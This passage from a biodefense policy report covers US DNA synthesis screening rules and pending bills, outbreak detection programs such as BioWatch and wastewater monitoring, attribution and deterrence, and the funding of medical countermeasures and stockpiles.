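| November 2026 policy | Executive policy, in full force from October 2027 | Buyers with federal life sciences funding | NIST |
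| Combined version of S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | NTI's recommendation, based on two pending bills | All buyers | NIST, under binding Commerce Department rules |

### Buyers outside the policy

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. This is a serious weakness because lone attackers, whom screening has the best chance of stopping, are unlikely to have federal research grants.

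The policy could still protect against them indirectly. A supplier that sells to universities needs certification, and it may find it simpler to use one screening system for all customers. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes the policy will have this effect. The White House wants agencies to implement the policy in a way that encourages suppliers to screen all orders, but NTI notes that the text contains no means of enforcing this. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

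Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80 percent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030, according to Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. It also wants 90 percent of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. These targets are useful measures of progress because they cover the whole market. The government could certify every supplier that universities use and still miss the first target if enough other companies did not screen.

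### The open letter and the bills

On June 3, 2026, a group of scientists, technologists and former officials published an open letter asking legislators to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and for the equipment that makes it. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped organize the letter. The signers include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

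The manufacturers' support is perhaps the most informative, because they would have to do the screening. They also have a commercial reason to want a law, since it would impose the same costs on competitors that now skip safeguards. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) says industry support is one reason the idea has political momentum, but also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. For example, large suppliers might favor a standard that a small competitor could not afford to meet. Having NIST write the tests would reduce this risk, as long as it doesn't rely too much on the largest firms for advice.

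Members of both parties support S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. NTI thinks each bill has strengths and wants Congress to merge them. Its preferred version would cover every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, whether or not the buyer has federal funds. The Commerce Department would have to issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years. NIST would test screeners, including with AI-designed sequences.

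A statute would also be harder to undo. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued for legislation in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) because "policy whiplash" between administrations could discourage companies from investing in screening. The fate of the 2024 framework supports this argument. But a law that fixed technical details could go out of date, so ARI also wants Congress to create a process for updating the rules without new legislation. In June, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked the White House science office what further legal authority, if any, it needed from Congress.

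The letter urged Congress to act before the current session ends in early January 2027, when both bills will expire unless they pass. NTI is now aiming for a law early in the next Congress. The bills have an advantage over proposals to regulate AI models because many of the companies that would bear the cost already support them.

### Whether screening catches AI-designed sequences

Most screening tools look for similarity to known dangerous sequences. A biological AI model can propose a variant of a dangerous protein that has a considerably different sequence but might still work the same way, so these tools may miss it. Microsoft researchers demonstrated this weakness with thousands of AI-designed variants of a much smaller set of dangerous proteins, then worked on a fix.

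*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026), a follow-up study of four recently patched tools, reports that two reliably detected AI-altered sequences as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes. The other two improved after upgrades. Detection at this length exceeded what the 2024 framework called for and matches the minimum length in the November 2026 policy.

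These results are encouraging because toolmakers fixed a weakness before anyone is known to have exploited it. They also show why independent testing matters, since before the upgrades two suppliers could both have used recently patched software and still had quite different protection. The 2024 framework let suppliers choose their own tools, but the new policy requires one that NIST has verified.

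The study tested software, so it doesn't show how well a supplier's staff would handle a flagged order. Detection rates also don't show how many of the missed designs would have worked in a laboratory, so a low rate might exaggerate the danger. A high rate could be reassuring only about the kinds of design the researchers tried.

Horvitz concludes that patches are not enough and that the field urgently needs other approaches. The think tank CSIS reaches a similar conclusion in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. It expects screening based on lists of known agents to miss AI-generated ones over time, and recommends a standard system that uses AI to recognize them. Such a system might predict what a sequence does instead of checking which organism it resembles. Its predictions would sometimes be wrong, so a more sensitive system could also flag more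 harmless orders. NIST will need to measure both missed threats and false alarms, and update its tests as biological AI models improve.

### Section 6615 and intelligence agencies' purchases

The intelligence act for fiscal year 2026 addresses a different risk, that intelligence agencies might depend on Chinese suppliers. Section 6615 of Public Law 119-60 requires the Director of National Intelligence to establish a purchasing policy by March 18, 2026. Agencies may buy a product made with synthetic DNA or RNA only if its final assembly and all significant processing take place in the United States and all or nearly all of its components come from the United States or an allied country.

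Agencies also may not contract with a Chinese biotechnology supplier that the Director considers a security or supply chain threat. The same rule covers American suppliers in which China owns a controlling interest. The ban could protect secrets as well as supplies, because an order for DNA may reveal which pathogens an agency is studying.

Section 6615 does not require the supplier to screen its orders. An American company could meet all the manufacturing conditions while selling dangerous sequences to other customers without any checks. Congress could encourage better screening by also limiting the agencies' purchases to certified suppliers.

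The Director may let agencies waive the restrictions. Section 6615 does not require anyone to tell Congress about a waiver, although section 6703 of the same act requires notice within 30 days when an agency waives that section's ban on contracts with Chinese military companies. The House Intelligence Committee would therefore have to ask how often agencies waive the section 6615 restrictions. Frequent waivers might mean that American and allied manufacturers can't yet supply what the agencies need.

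### Surplus laboratory equipment

Someone who has the right DNA still needs equipment to work with it, and the federal government has been selling some of that equipment with few checks. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Watchdog Report Requested by E&C Leaders Finds Disposal of High-Risk Laboratory Equipment* summarizes GAO's findings on sales of unneeded laboratory equipment from fiscal years 2022 through 2025.

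Some of the equipment was subject to export controls, which require a license to send certain items to countries of concern. Agencies sold it to individuals and companies, including apparent resellers. They also failed to tell the General Services Administration, which manages disposal of surplus federal property, that the items were controlled. In an undercover test, GAO investigators with false identities were able to bid on or request equipment of concern.

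In its headline, the committee describes the sales as exposing the country to a "severe bioterrorism threat," a stronger claim than the findings it reports. GAO found that few of the sales involved controlled equipment, and the committee identifies no buyer who used it for a weapon. Much laboratory equipment also has ordinary uses, and cheap surplus machines help schools and small laboratories do research.

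Most of the experts GAO consulted identified 16 more types of equipment that could present a risk but are not on the export control list, so even full compliance with the current rules would leave gaps. HHS, the Department of Agriculture and the General Services Administration generally agreed with GAO's recommendations, and HHS has begun to act on them.

Better checks on these sales would probably cost little, since the government owns the equipment and can decide who may buy it. They would not affect private sales of similar machines. The government might sensibly require proof of identity and purpose from buyers of the riskiest items, and destroy any of those items without a suitable buyer.

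### Cost and false alarms

Much of the cost of screening comes from reviewing harmless orders flagged by mistake. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, ten of which are dangerous. A tool that catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless orders would produce about 10,000 false alarms, or roughly 1,100 for every dangerous order it caught. If an expert took an hour to review each false alarm, the work would occupy about five people full time.

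The industry as a whole could afford five salaries, but the reviews would affect some suppliers and laboratories more than others. A small supplier might need a specialist for only a few orders a month, and a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses might have many of its orders delayed. These delays matter most in an outbreak, when scientists need pieces of a new pathogen quickly to develop tests and vaccines. Esvelt also expects the new policy to create a great deal of work for institutions' biosafety officers.

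Several measures could reduce this burden without weakening the checks. Suppliers could review orders faster for laboratories that have proved their identity and explained their research, while still screening each sequence. Small suppliers could share an outside screening service, which Hopkins recommends expanding. NIST could publish target review times and measure false alarms, since Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 include keeping DNA cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get.

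### Foreign suppliers

American law can't directly control a foreign supplier that has no American customers, but the United States is an attractive market. If suppliers had to screen orders to sell there, some would probably use the same system everywhere, and Hopkins argues that this could spread screening faster than diplomacy would. The effect would be stronger under a law covering all American buyers than under a policy covering only those with federal grants.

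Other governments are working on similar rules. Hopkins discusses efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. According to ARI (2026), the European Commission has included gene synthesis screening in a biotechnology bill. If these rules differ too much, suppliers will have to pay for several systems. Hopkins therefore recommends that the United States align its requirements with international standards.

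American screening would do little to stop a buyer abroad from using a supplier in a country without such rules, or a state program from using its own synthesis equipment. Its main benefit is to make an attack harder for individuals and small groups who depend on commercial suppliers. That seems worth the modest cost of reviewing orders, especially since many large suppliers already do so.

Gronvall supports screening but would put more resources into vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defenses that also work against natural pandemics. Those defenses cost far more than screening, so cutting screening would free little money for them.

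## Detecting an outbreak and tracing its source

DNA screening will miss some attacks and can't prevent natural outbreaks, so biodefense also depends on detecting outbreaks early. The United States monitors sewage, city air and arriving travelers, but most of these tests detect only known pathogens. Federal funding for sequencing pathogens' genomes also fell by more than half in fiscal year 2026. AI could help find unfamiliar organisms, although false alarms limit how far officials can rely on it. Tracing an outbreak to a culprit is harder than detecting it and usually takes more than genetic evidence.

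### From a sample to an alert

Detecting an outbreak starts with a sample. Hospitals can test patients, but many people wait days before seeing a doctor, who may then order the wrong test. Wastewater testing covers everyone who uses a sewer, including people who never seek care. Air samplers can detect a release before anyone feels ill, and swabs from travelers show which pathogens are arriving from abroad.

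A laboratory then looks for genetic material. *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods. Tests based on the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) are the fastest and most sensitive, but they find only the pathogens they are designed to find. Hybrid capture searches for a long list of known pathogens at once. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it could reveal a pathogen that is not on any list, including an engineered one, but it costs more and typically takes at least several days.

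Next, an analyst decides whether the result is unusual. Measles in a town with no known cases is clearly a warning. An unfamiliar sequence is harder to interpret, because sewage contains many harmless microbes that scientists have never cataloged. The same signal also means something different in a sewer system serving ten thousand people than in one serving a million.

The laboratory confirms the result with another test or a fresh sample. Health officials then look for patients and warn hospitals, but this step often fails. Adalja and colleagues found that some monitoring programs have no connection to the local officials who would have to act, and that results from some airports do not routinely reach the nearest city.

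### What earlier detection is worth

Suppose ten people catch a new virus on the same day and the total number of infections doubles every five days. After *t* days, the total is 10 × 2^(*t*/5).

| Day officials recognize the outbreak | Doublings so far | People infected so far |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 160 |
| 30 | 6 | 640 |
| 40 | 8 | 2,560 |
| 50 | 10 | 10,240 |

Because infections in this outbreak double every five days, officials who recognize it on day 30 instead of day 50 face one sixteenth as many. Time saved at any step counts equally, so a laboratory that takes five extra days to report a result cancels the benefit of collecting the sample five days sooner. If infections doubled every ten days, detecting the outbreak 20 days earlier would cut the number only to a quarter.

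Real outbreaks don't double at a fixed rate for long, because people change their behavior and become immune. Early detection helps only if officials use the extra time, for example to isolate patients or start developing a vaccine.

### BioWatch

BioWatch is the main civilian system built specifically to detect a biological attack. According to OMB's *Homeland Security Biowatch Program*, the federal government manages it, local agencies run it, and its air samplers check around the clock for a small set of biological agents. It began after the 2001 anthrax mailings to news organizations and senators, and now covers more than 30 major cities.

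The system is weak against AI-designed pathogens because they would probably not be among the agents it tests for. Its tests also came back positive 149 times between 2003 and 2014, and officials linked none of the results to an attack. One possible reason is that some harmless soil bacteria are close relatives of the agents on the list.

BioWatch is not especially expensive. FEMA (2026) offered state and local governments $35 million in BioWatch grants in July, after an earlier $10 million round described in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) document *Homeland Security BioWatch Program* (2026). But DHS has struggled to replace BioWatch. It paused one successor pending an assessment of that system's capabilities, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*.

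In *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, defense analyst Al Mauroni (2026) blames both DHS and Congress. He recalls that a contractor offered an improved version of the air-sampling system, but it cost more and DHS could not test it properly. Congress declined to fund upgrades, yet nobody wanted to close a system that might one day detect a real attack. He also thinks critics who focus on air samplers ignore the country's other preparations.

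### Wastewater and travelers

CDC launched the National Wastewater Surveillance System, which receives data from all 50 states, in September 2020. *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance* (Shafer, 2026) reports that wastewater monitoring in Wisconsin detected one of two unrelated measles cases in February 2026. Monitoring has also detected a single case in Cook County, Illinois, and found measles in Houston before doctors reported any cases. These examples show that the method can be extremely sensitive but isn't consistently so, and they are too few to establish how often it misses an outbreak.

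CDC also tests volunteers arriving at selected airports. The program had enrolled more than a million people by January 2026, according to CDC (2026). Laboratories first test swabs in pooled batches to save money. If a pool is positive, they test its samples individually and sequence the positive ones (*US Air Travel Biosurveillance Program Surpasses 1 Million Participants*, 2026). CDC tests wastewater from aircraft as well. In late 2021 the program found new variants of the coronavirus up to six weeks before others reported them.

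The immediate problem for both programs is funding. Adalja and colleagues report that CDC spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance from fiscal year 2020 through 2025, mostly from emergency funds. That money paid for about 1,500 sampling sites, which gave some coverage to 45 percent of the population. Funding fell to $155 million in fiscal year 2026, and the president requested $70 million for 2027.

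NEHA, an association of environmental health workers, warned that CDC would have no money for the national wastewater program after September 30, 2026. The program continued past that date, since CDC was still updating its *National Wastewater Data for Respiratory Viruses* (2026) on October 9, but its long-term funding remains uncertain. Around the start of December, days after the United States lost its measles elimination status, members of both parties backed a bill to strengthen wastewater monitoring, according to The Sumter Item's *U.S. measles outbreak prompts bipartisan call for more wastewater testing* (2026).

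The administration wants to spend more on some newer systems. CDC's 2027 budget request supports "Biothreat Radar," which would include metagenomic testing at ports of entry. DHS officials promised "large investments" in biosurveillance in September. The department already tests about 16 detection technologies at a time in boxes in the New York subway and may add sites in Austin, Miami and Seattle, according to *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (Wilkinson, 2026).

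### What AI adds, and the false alarm problem

AI is most useful for metagenomic sequencing, which produces far more data than people can read. IFP's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* proposes spending up to $100 million a year on a federal system in which AI models would analyze billions of fragments of genetic code a day. A model could detect that an unknown sequence is spreading between cities or resembles part of a dangerous virus.

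DHS is running a prize competition worth nearly $1 million for algorithms that can find known, new and unknown threats in this kind of data. It chose eight finalists in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026). The department wants to stop relying on libraries of known pathogens.

Sequencing costs may no longer be the main obstacle. Adalja and colleagues report that a Houston program can run metagenomic tests for as little as $500 per sample. Testing 1,000 sewer systems twice a week at that price would cost $52 million a year, not much more than the 2026 BioWatch grants.

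It would also produce 104,000 results a year. If an algorithm wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, health departments would have to investigate 20 false alarms a week, perhaps for years before a real attack. Staff would probably start to ignore them. Cutting the error rate to 0.1 percent would leave about two a week, which a national team could handle.

A stricter algorithm raises fewer false alarms but may detect an outbreak later, because it needs a stronger signal. If infections double every five days, waiting ten days for certainty means four times as many infections. Taking a second sample removes some errors, such as laboratory contamination, but not false alarms caused by a harmless microbe that is new to science, since the microbe will still be in the sewer the next day.

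It would therefore be sensible to match the response to the strength of the evidence. One odd result might lead only to a second test, while the same result in several cities could justify warning hospitals. However, AI can't fix the underlying data. CDC and the Pentagon run largely separate systems, and programs label and report results differently.

### Tracing the source

Attribution draws on genetic evidence, epidemiology and intelligence. Scientists look for signs of engineering in the pathogen's genome and compare it with those of stored samples, which may link it to a particular strain or even a laboratory's stock. Epidemiologists reconstruct where and when people became ill. If many people in one place fall ill at once with no link to earlier cases, they were probably exposed to the same source, though contaminated food can produce the same pattern as an attack.

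Intelligence agencies and the FBI look for plans, purchases and conversations. AI developers' records could help them, as could the order records that DNA suppliers must keep under the new screening policy. Health investigators would need to see some of this material, and whether they can depends on how well agencies share biological intelligence.

Genetic evidence can identify an organism, but it rarely shows by itself who released it. Several laboratories may hold the same strain, and someone could steal it from any of them. Whether a virus was engineered also doesn't establish whether its release was deliberate, since an attacker could use a natural virus and an engineered one could escape by accident. AI makes tracing harder because a design from a widely available model may contain few clues to the laboratory that used it.

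The 2001 anthrax case shows how hard it is to trace an attack to its source, even with good physical evidence. The letters killed five people and sickened 17 others, and many people at first suspected al Qaeda (Mauroni, 2026, *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax*). Almost seven years later, prosecutors declared that Bruce Ivins, an Army biodefense scientist, had acted alone. They pointed to a flask of spores in his laboratory (PBS NewsHour, *Years After Anthrax Attacks, Bioterrorism Threat Still Looms*).

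Other people had access to the flask, so the FBI also relied on evidence about Ivins's behavior and working hours. He had killed himself the week before the announcement, and the case never went to trial. An expert panel concluded in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from, and PBS News covered a documentary that questioned the evidence. Investigators of a covert release would also have to prove that it was deliberate, which the letters had made obvious in this case.

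### Deterrence by resilience

Governments usually try to deter an attack by threatening to punish it or by making it unlikely to succeed. *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall's August 2026 report for the Belfer Center, argues that these approaches are increasingly inadequate because AI, cheap DNA and automated laboratories give more people dangerous abilities. It proposes making adversaries doubt that an attack would work, spread widely or gain them anything. Early detection would keep an outbreak small, attribution would expose the attacker, and a quick recovery would limit the damage. Much of this still deters attacks by making them likely to fail, but the report puts unusual weight on what happens after an attack has begun.

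Detection and attribution are most likely to deter a state considering a secret attack, because a government that expected to be found out would have more reason to fear retaliation. According to CGSR, participants at a 2026 workshop expected attackers to use biological weapons covertly, which makes timely detection and attribution central to deterrence. Nuclear deterrence depends on quickly knowing who attacked, as the European Leadership Network's *Deterrence Without Destruction* points out, and biological attacks are harder to attribute.

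Resilience would do less to deter an assassination, because the attacker needs to harm only one person. A determined state might respond by developing weapons that are harder to detect or trace, as US intelligence agencies say some already are. Deterrence also requires an adversary to believe in the defenses, which is difficult when the president's public budget request would cut genomic surveillance by more than half.

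Some attackers probably can't be deterred. A terrorist group that plans to claim responsibility doesn't fear attribution, and someone who expects to die has little reason to fear punishment. Strong defenses might persuade a group to choose another weapon, but only if the group knows about those defenses and cares whether its attack succeeds. Deterrence also can't prevent accidents or natural outbreaks, because nobody decides to cause them.

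Hummel (2026) writes in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* that terrorists have experimented only with crude weapons of low lethality since 2001. Lack of skill seems a more likely explanation than deterrence, so terrorists may develop deadlier weapons if AI gives them real help.

Better detection is worthwhile despite these objections, because it would limit the harm from a natural pandemic or from an attacker it didn't deter. But resilience can't replace DNA screening and safeguards on AI models, which can stop people who wouldn't be deterred by the threat of failure or punishment.

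### Proposals for a national system

Sherwood-Randall wants Congress to set legal requirements for how much of the country biological monitoring covers and how quickly it detects a threat. The report also recommends more wastewater and metagenomic testing, long-term contracts with sequencing laboratories, and a dedicated biosecurity team in HHS. A Biological Early Warning Trust Fund would pay for monitoring over several years, release emergency money automatically, and match state spending. The fund seems like a good approach because laboratories can't keep skilled staff if their funding might disappear each September.

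To help trace an outbreak to its source, the report proposes turning the intelligence research program FELIX (Finding Engineering-Linked Indicators) into a permanent service. The service would keep a library of the genetic signatures of laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens and develop AI tools to recognize AI-designed organisms. FELIX belongs to ODNI's research arm, so the House Intelligence Committee could include this proposal in its yearly bill.

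In February 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published its working group's report, *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*, by Friedrichs and coauthors. The report emphasizes who should be in charge. Under its proposals, CDC would combine monitoring data from every federal agency, and a new White House office with influence over budgets would coordinate the work. The State Department would negotiate for data and samples from abroad, because leaving the World Health Organization cut the country's supply of international samples by 60 percent.

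The CSIS group also wants ODNI to restore a unit for biological threat intelligence. Two months earlier, Congress had ordered the closure of ODNI's biosecurity center.

Its most contentious proposal is to shut down BioWatch and have CDC build a national system around Biothreat Radar, wastewater, metagenomic sequencing and traveler testing. Those methods cover more pathogens, but they mostly work only after people are infected. An air sampler can detect anthrax, which does not spread from person to person, early enough for exposed people to take antibiotics. DHS should probably keep BioWatch running in the highest-risk places until one of the technologies in the subway boxes proves better at that.

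## Medical countermeasures and the biodefense budget

Detecting an outbreak early helps most if doctors can treat the disease. Many medical countermeasures have no commercial market, so the federal government pays to develop them, promises to buy them and stockpiles them. Congress rejected the main cuts President Trump proposed to this work for fiscal year 2026, and he has proposed similar cuts for 2027. Temporary funding for these programs ends on December 11, 2026, and several legal powers that support them expire on December 31.

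### Why the government is the customer

A company that develops a smallpox drug can't expect to sell it to millions of patients, as it could with a cholesterol drug, because nobody has caught smallpox since 1978. The drug would be extremely valuable in an attack, but an attack may never happen, so governments are almost the only buyers. The government may also lose interest before the drug is ready.

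The government reduces these risks by funding products at several stages, from NIH's early research to BARDA's support for late clinical trials and larger-scale manufacturing. BARDA buys the first supplies through Project BioShield, a fund it manages, and the Strategic National Stockpile later takes over the product and replaces doses as they expire. By March 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, licensed or cleared BARDA-supported products 110 times, up from 86 in January 2024, according to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026).

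The transfer of products from Project BioShield to the stockpile is a weak point. Two moved in fiscal year 2025, and up to eleven more could follow by 2029. ASPR lists the cost of replacing these products as rising from $126 million in 2025 to $947 million in 2029, nearly as much as the whole stockpile received in 2026. (The listed costs add up to $2.8 billion over five years, but the accompanying text gives a total of $854 million.) If the stockpile's budget can't cover these costs, a manufacturer with no other customers may stop making its product, and the government would lose what it spent on development.

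### Project BioShield

After the attacks of 2001, Congress passed a bioterrorism preparedness law in 2002 and the Project BioShield Act in 2004, as ASPR's *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026) recounts. Project BioShield had $5.6 billion to spend over ten years, which assured companies that they would have a buyer.

Companies received most of this money only when they delivered a product. The first large contract, for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, went to VaxGen, a small company. VaxGen ran into technical problems, and HHS canceled the contract in 2006. Congress created BARDA that year, partly to share the cost of developing products before the government bought them.

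Project BioShield's ten-year fund has ended, and Congress now sets the program's budget every year. A company that needs eight years to develop a drug therefore has to count on Congress to fund the program in each of those years.

Project BioShield buys products against 17 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that the Department of Homeland Security has identified. A pathogen designed with AI might not be among them, and existing vaccines might not work against it. BARDA had $10 million in 2026 for "Disease X," a placeholder for an unknown future pathogen, but the president's 2027 request includes none. BARDA could still use other funds to develop drugs that work against many viruses.

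### What AI could speed up

AI could probably save the most time in design. Biological AI models can help researchers compare thousands of possible antibodies on a computer and make only the most promising ones. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also recommends using AI to summarize research and identify the best ways to test a product. AI might help manufacturers too, for example by adjusting production or spotting a faulty batch.

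Designing a vaccine faster does not always make it available much sooner. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the release of the virus's genome in January 2020, but the FDA did not authorize the vaccine until December. Testing, manufacturing and review took almost all of the time in between. Faster design would help more with a drug against an unfamiliar virus, since finding a good candidate could otherwise take years.

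Trials are harder to shorten because people take weeks to develop immunity, and researchers must wait to see who falls ill or suffers side effects. AI could help researchers avoid testing a poor candidate or choose trial sites where the disease is spreading, but it can't speed up volunteers' immune responses.

Laboratory capacity is another limit. Only two laboratories in the world, one of them run by CDC, are approved to work with live smallpox virus, so even if AI suggested a hundred new smallpox drugs, scientists could test them against the live virus only there. Factories, trained staff and raw materials also limit production. The government will therefore get more from AI if it also pays for laboratories, trial networks and spare manufacturing capacity before an outbreak.

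### The Apollo Program for Biodefense

In January 2021, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense published a much larger plan, the Apollo Program for Biodefense. It set out 15 technology priorities, such as vaccine candidates prepared in advance for representative viruses and factories that can switch quickly between products. The commission estimated that the program would run for ten years and cost about $10 billion a year, roughly three times ASPR's budget request for 2027.

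In July 2026 the commission added AI as a sixteenth priority and recommended investment in six areas:

- monitoring and forecasting disease
- diagnostics, countermeasure discovery and response planning
- tracing the source of an outbreak
- marking and tracking AI-generated sequences
- testing AI models before release
- screening DNA suppliers and automated laboratories

The update does not estimate what any of these would cost, so Congress can't tell how much of the existing $10 billion they would use or how much more they would need. It does list what the work requires, including secure access to the best AI systems, well-organized biological data, and people trained in both AI and biodefense. The commission wants these in place before a crisis, which is sensible because a government that starts collecting data and hiring experts after an outbreak begins would lose much of the time AI might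 save.

The commission wrote in 2024 that the Apollo Program for Biodefense could eliminate pandemics within ten years, and that this was more achievable than the Moon landing had been in 1961. That seems overconfident, because the Moon landing was mainly an engineering problem for one country, while ending pandemics also depends on foreign governments reporting outbreaks and people accepting vaccines. The program could still be worth its cost if it made pandemics rarer or shorter.

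### The fiscal 2027 request

The president's request begins the yearly budget process but provides no money. The table's figures are in millions of dollars and come from ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*.

| Program | 2025 final | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA advanced research and development | 1,015 | 1,050 | 654 |
| Project BioShield | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Pandemic influenza | 308 | 308 | 308 |
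| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | 938 |
| Pandemic preparedness and biodefense | 10 | 10 | 327 |
| Hospital Preparedness Program grants | 240 | 240 | 0 |

About $105 million of BARDA's apparent cut is money for salaries and expenses that would move to another part of the budget. The remaining cut of $290 million is 31 percent of comparable 2026 funding. ASPR expects BARDA to aim for much the same results in 2027 as in 2026, so BARDA would have to achieve considerably more with each dollar. The stockpile's apparent cut consists entirely of costs that would move elsewhere.

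The largest increase would pay for a reserve of active ingredients for essential medicines, according to ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026). The reserve could prevent shortages of ordinary drugs in a pandemic, especially if a foreign supplier stopped exports, but it would not produce a treatment for a new disease.

Congress rejected several of these cuts for 2026. Trump proposed the same $725 million for Project BioShield that year, and Congress provided $850 million. Congress also provided $240 million for hospital preparedness grants, for which he had proposed nothing, and $1 billion for the stockpile, for which he had proposed $750 million.

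The House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 in June to approve its own health spending bill for 2027, according to its announcement, *Committee Approves FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education Appropriations Act* (2026). R&D World reports that the bill would increase funding for Project BioShield and the stockpile but cut the Hospital Preparedness Program by $237 million. This could leave hospitals less prepared to use the larger stockpile.

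### What the agencies say they need

ASPR estimates in its multiyear budget that four HHS agencies need $66.9 billion for countermeasures from fiscal year 2025 through 2029. About 65 percent would go to emerging diseases and to products that work against several threats. That emphasis also suits defense against AI-designed pathogens. ASPR calculates that the agencies would be $33.5 billion short if funding stayed at the level of the president's 2026 request.

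Congress gave BARDA's programs and the stockpile about $675 million more in 2026 than the president requested. If it added that much each year through 2029, the shortfall would shrink by about $2 billion. The remaining $31 billion or so depends on the agencies' professional judgment of their needs, which they did not have to weigh against other uses of the money. For BARDA and the programs it runs, the estimate rises from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027. BARDA would probably struggle to spend such a large increase well in a single year.

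Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations criticized the document for lacking a cohesive plan, according to *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. The law requires a new version by March 15 each year, but ASPR released this one in July 2026, more than two years after the last. By law, the document goes to the appropriations and health committees, not the intelligence committees.

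### From request to spending

Reported biodefense funding figures can be estimates of need, budget requests or authorized amounts. For fiscal year 2027, BARDA, Project BioShield and the pandemic influenza program need an estimated $13.7 billion, but the president requested about $1.7 billion for them, excluding the salaries he wants to move. Congress could authorize an amount between the two, but the authorization would not itself provide any money.

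An appropriation lets the agency sign contracts. Payment often comes later, as a company completes its trials or delivers doses, so money Congress approved in 2026 might pay for a vaccine that arrives in 2028. A large appropriation therefore does not mean that the country already has more vaccine.

### Temporary funding and expiring powers

Fiscal year 2027 began on October 1, 2026, without a full-year health budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), the August text of the temporary funding measure, funds programs at their 2026 rates until December 11. For now, that protects BARDA from the president's proposed cut. But agencies generally can't start projects that had no funding in 2026, so a new AI program might have to wait. Agencies may also have to delay large grants they usually pay out at the start of the fiscal year.

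On December 8, Representative Tom Cole, an Oklahoma Republican, offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), which would extend temporary funding to March 19, 2027. By then, nearly half the fiscal year would have passed, and the new Congress would have to set the health budget for the rest of it.

Several preparedness powers have a separate deadline of December 31, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expiring Health Provisions* (2026). In addition to the power to reassign state and local health workers, they include:

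- **Protection from antitrust law.** Companies that develop countermeasures can meet with HHS and agree on how to work together. Without this protection, two vaccine makers that divided up production in an emergency might risk a lawsuit.
- **Secrecy for some BARDA information.** BARDA can withhold information from public records requests if releasing it could harm national security, for example by revealing a gap in the country's defenses.
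- **Emergency hiring.** HHS can quickly appoint temporary medical staff to the National Disaster Medical System, which sends teams to help after disasters.

Three advisory committees, on the needs of children, older people and people with disabilities in disasters, would also expire.

Congress has kept such powers in force through short extensions since many provisions of the preparedness act lapsed in 2023. One extension ran only until September 30, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The House amendment of December 8 contains a title on "public health and other extenders," so Congress may extend them again. The pending bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Neal Dunn would replace these extensions with a full renewal.

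### Biological work inside the intelligence budget

Project BioShield's funding is public, but intelligence agencies' spending on biological threats is not. The National Intelligence Program pays for most national-level intelligence work, and the Military Intelligence Program supports the armed forces. The government publishes a total for each but keeps nearly all the details secret, many of them in the classified annex.

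| Fiscal year | National program request | Military program request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $73.4 billion | $28.2 billion | $101.6 billion |
| 2026 | $81.9 billion | $33.6 billion | $115.5 billion |
| 2027 | $81.9 billion | $50.0 billion | $131.9 billion |

The figures for 2025 and 2026 are from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the 2027 military figure is from the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*.

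The Senate Intelligence Committee's reports for 2026 and 2027 both give a request of $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program. The Director of National Intelligence announced that same amount in both years, in ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2026 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2025) and *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). Congress may appropriate more or less than the request. For 2025 it appropriated $73.3 billion, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025).

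These totals don't show how much agencies spend on tracking biological threats. If agencies spent $40 million a year on tracking foreign biological weapons and then doubled it, the increase would be about 0.05 percent of the national program, too small to notice in a total published to the nearest $100 million. Agencies could also cut the work in half while the total rose. Even an auditor with access to the accounts might find this spending hard to separate out, because an analyst who studies a Chinese laboratory could belong to a China team, and a satellite that photographs the laboratory also photographs missile sites.

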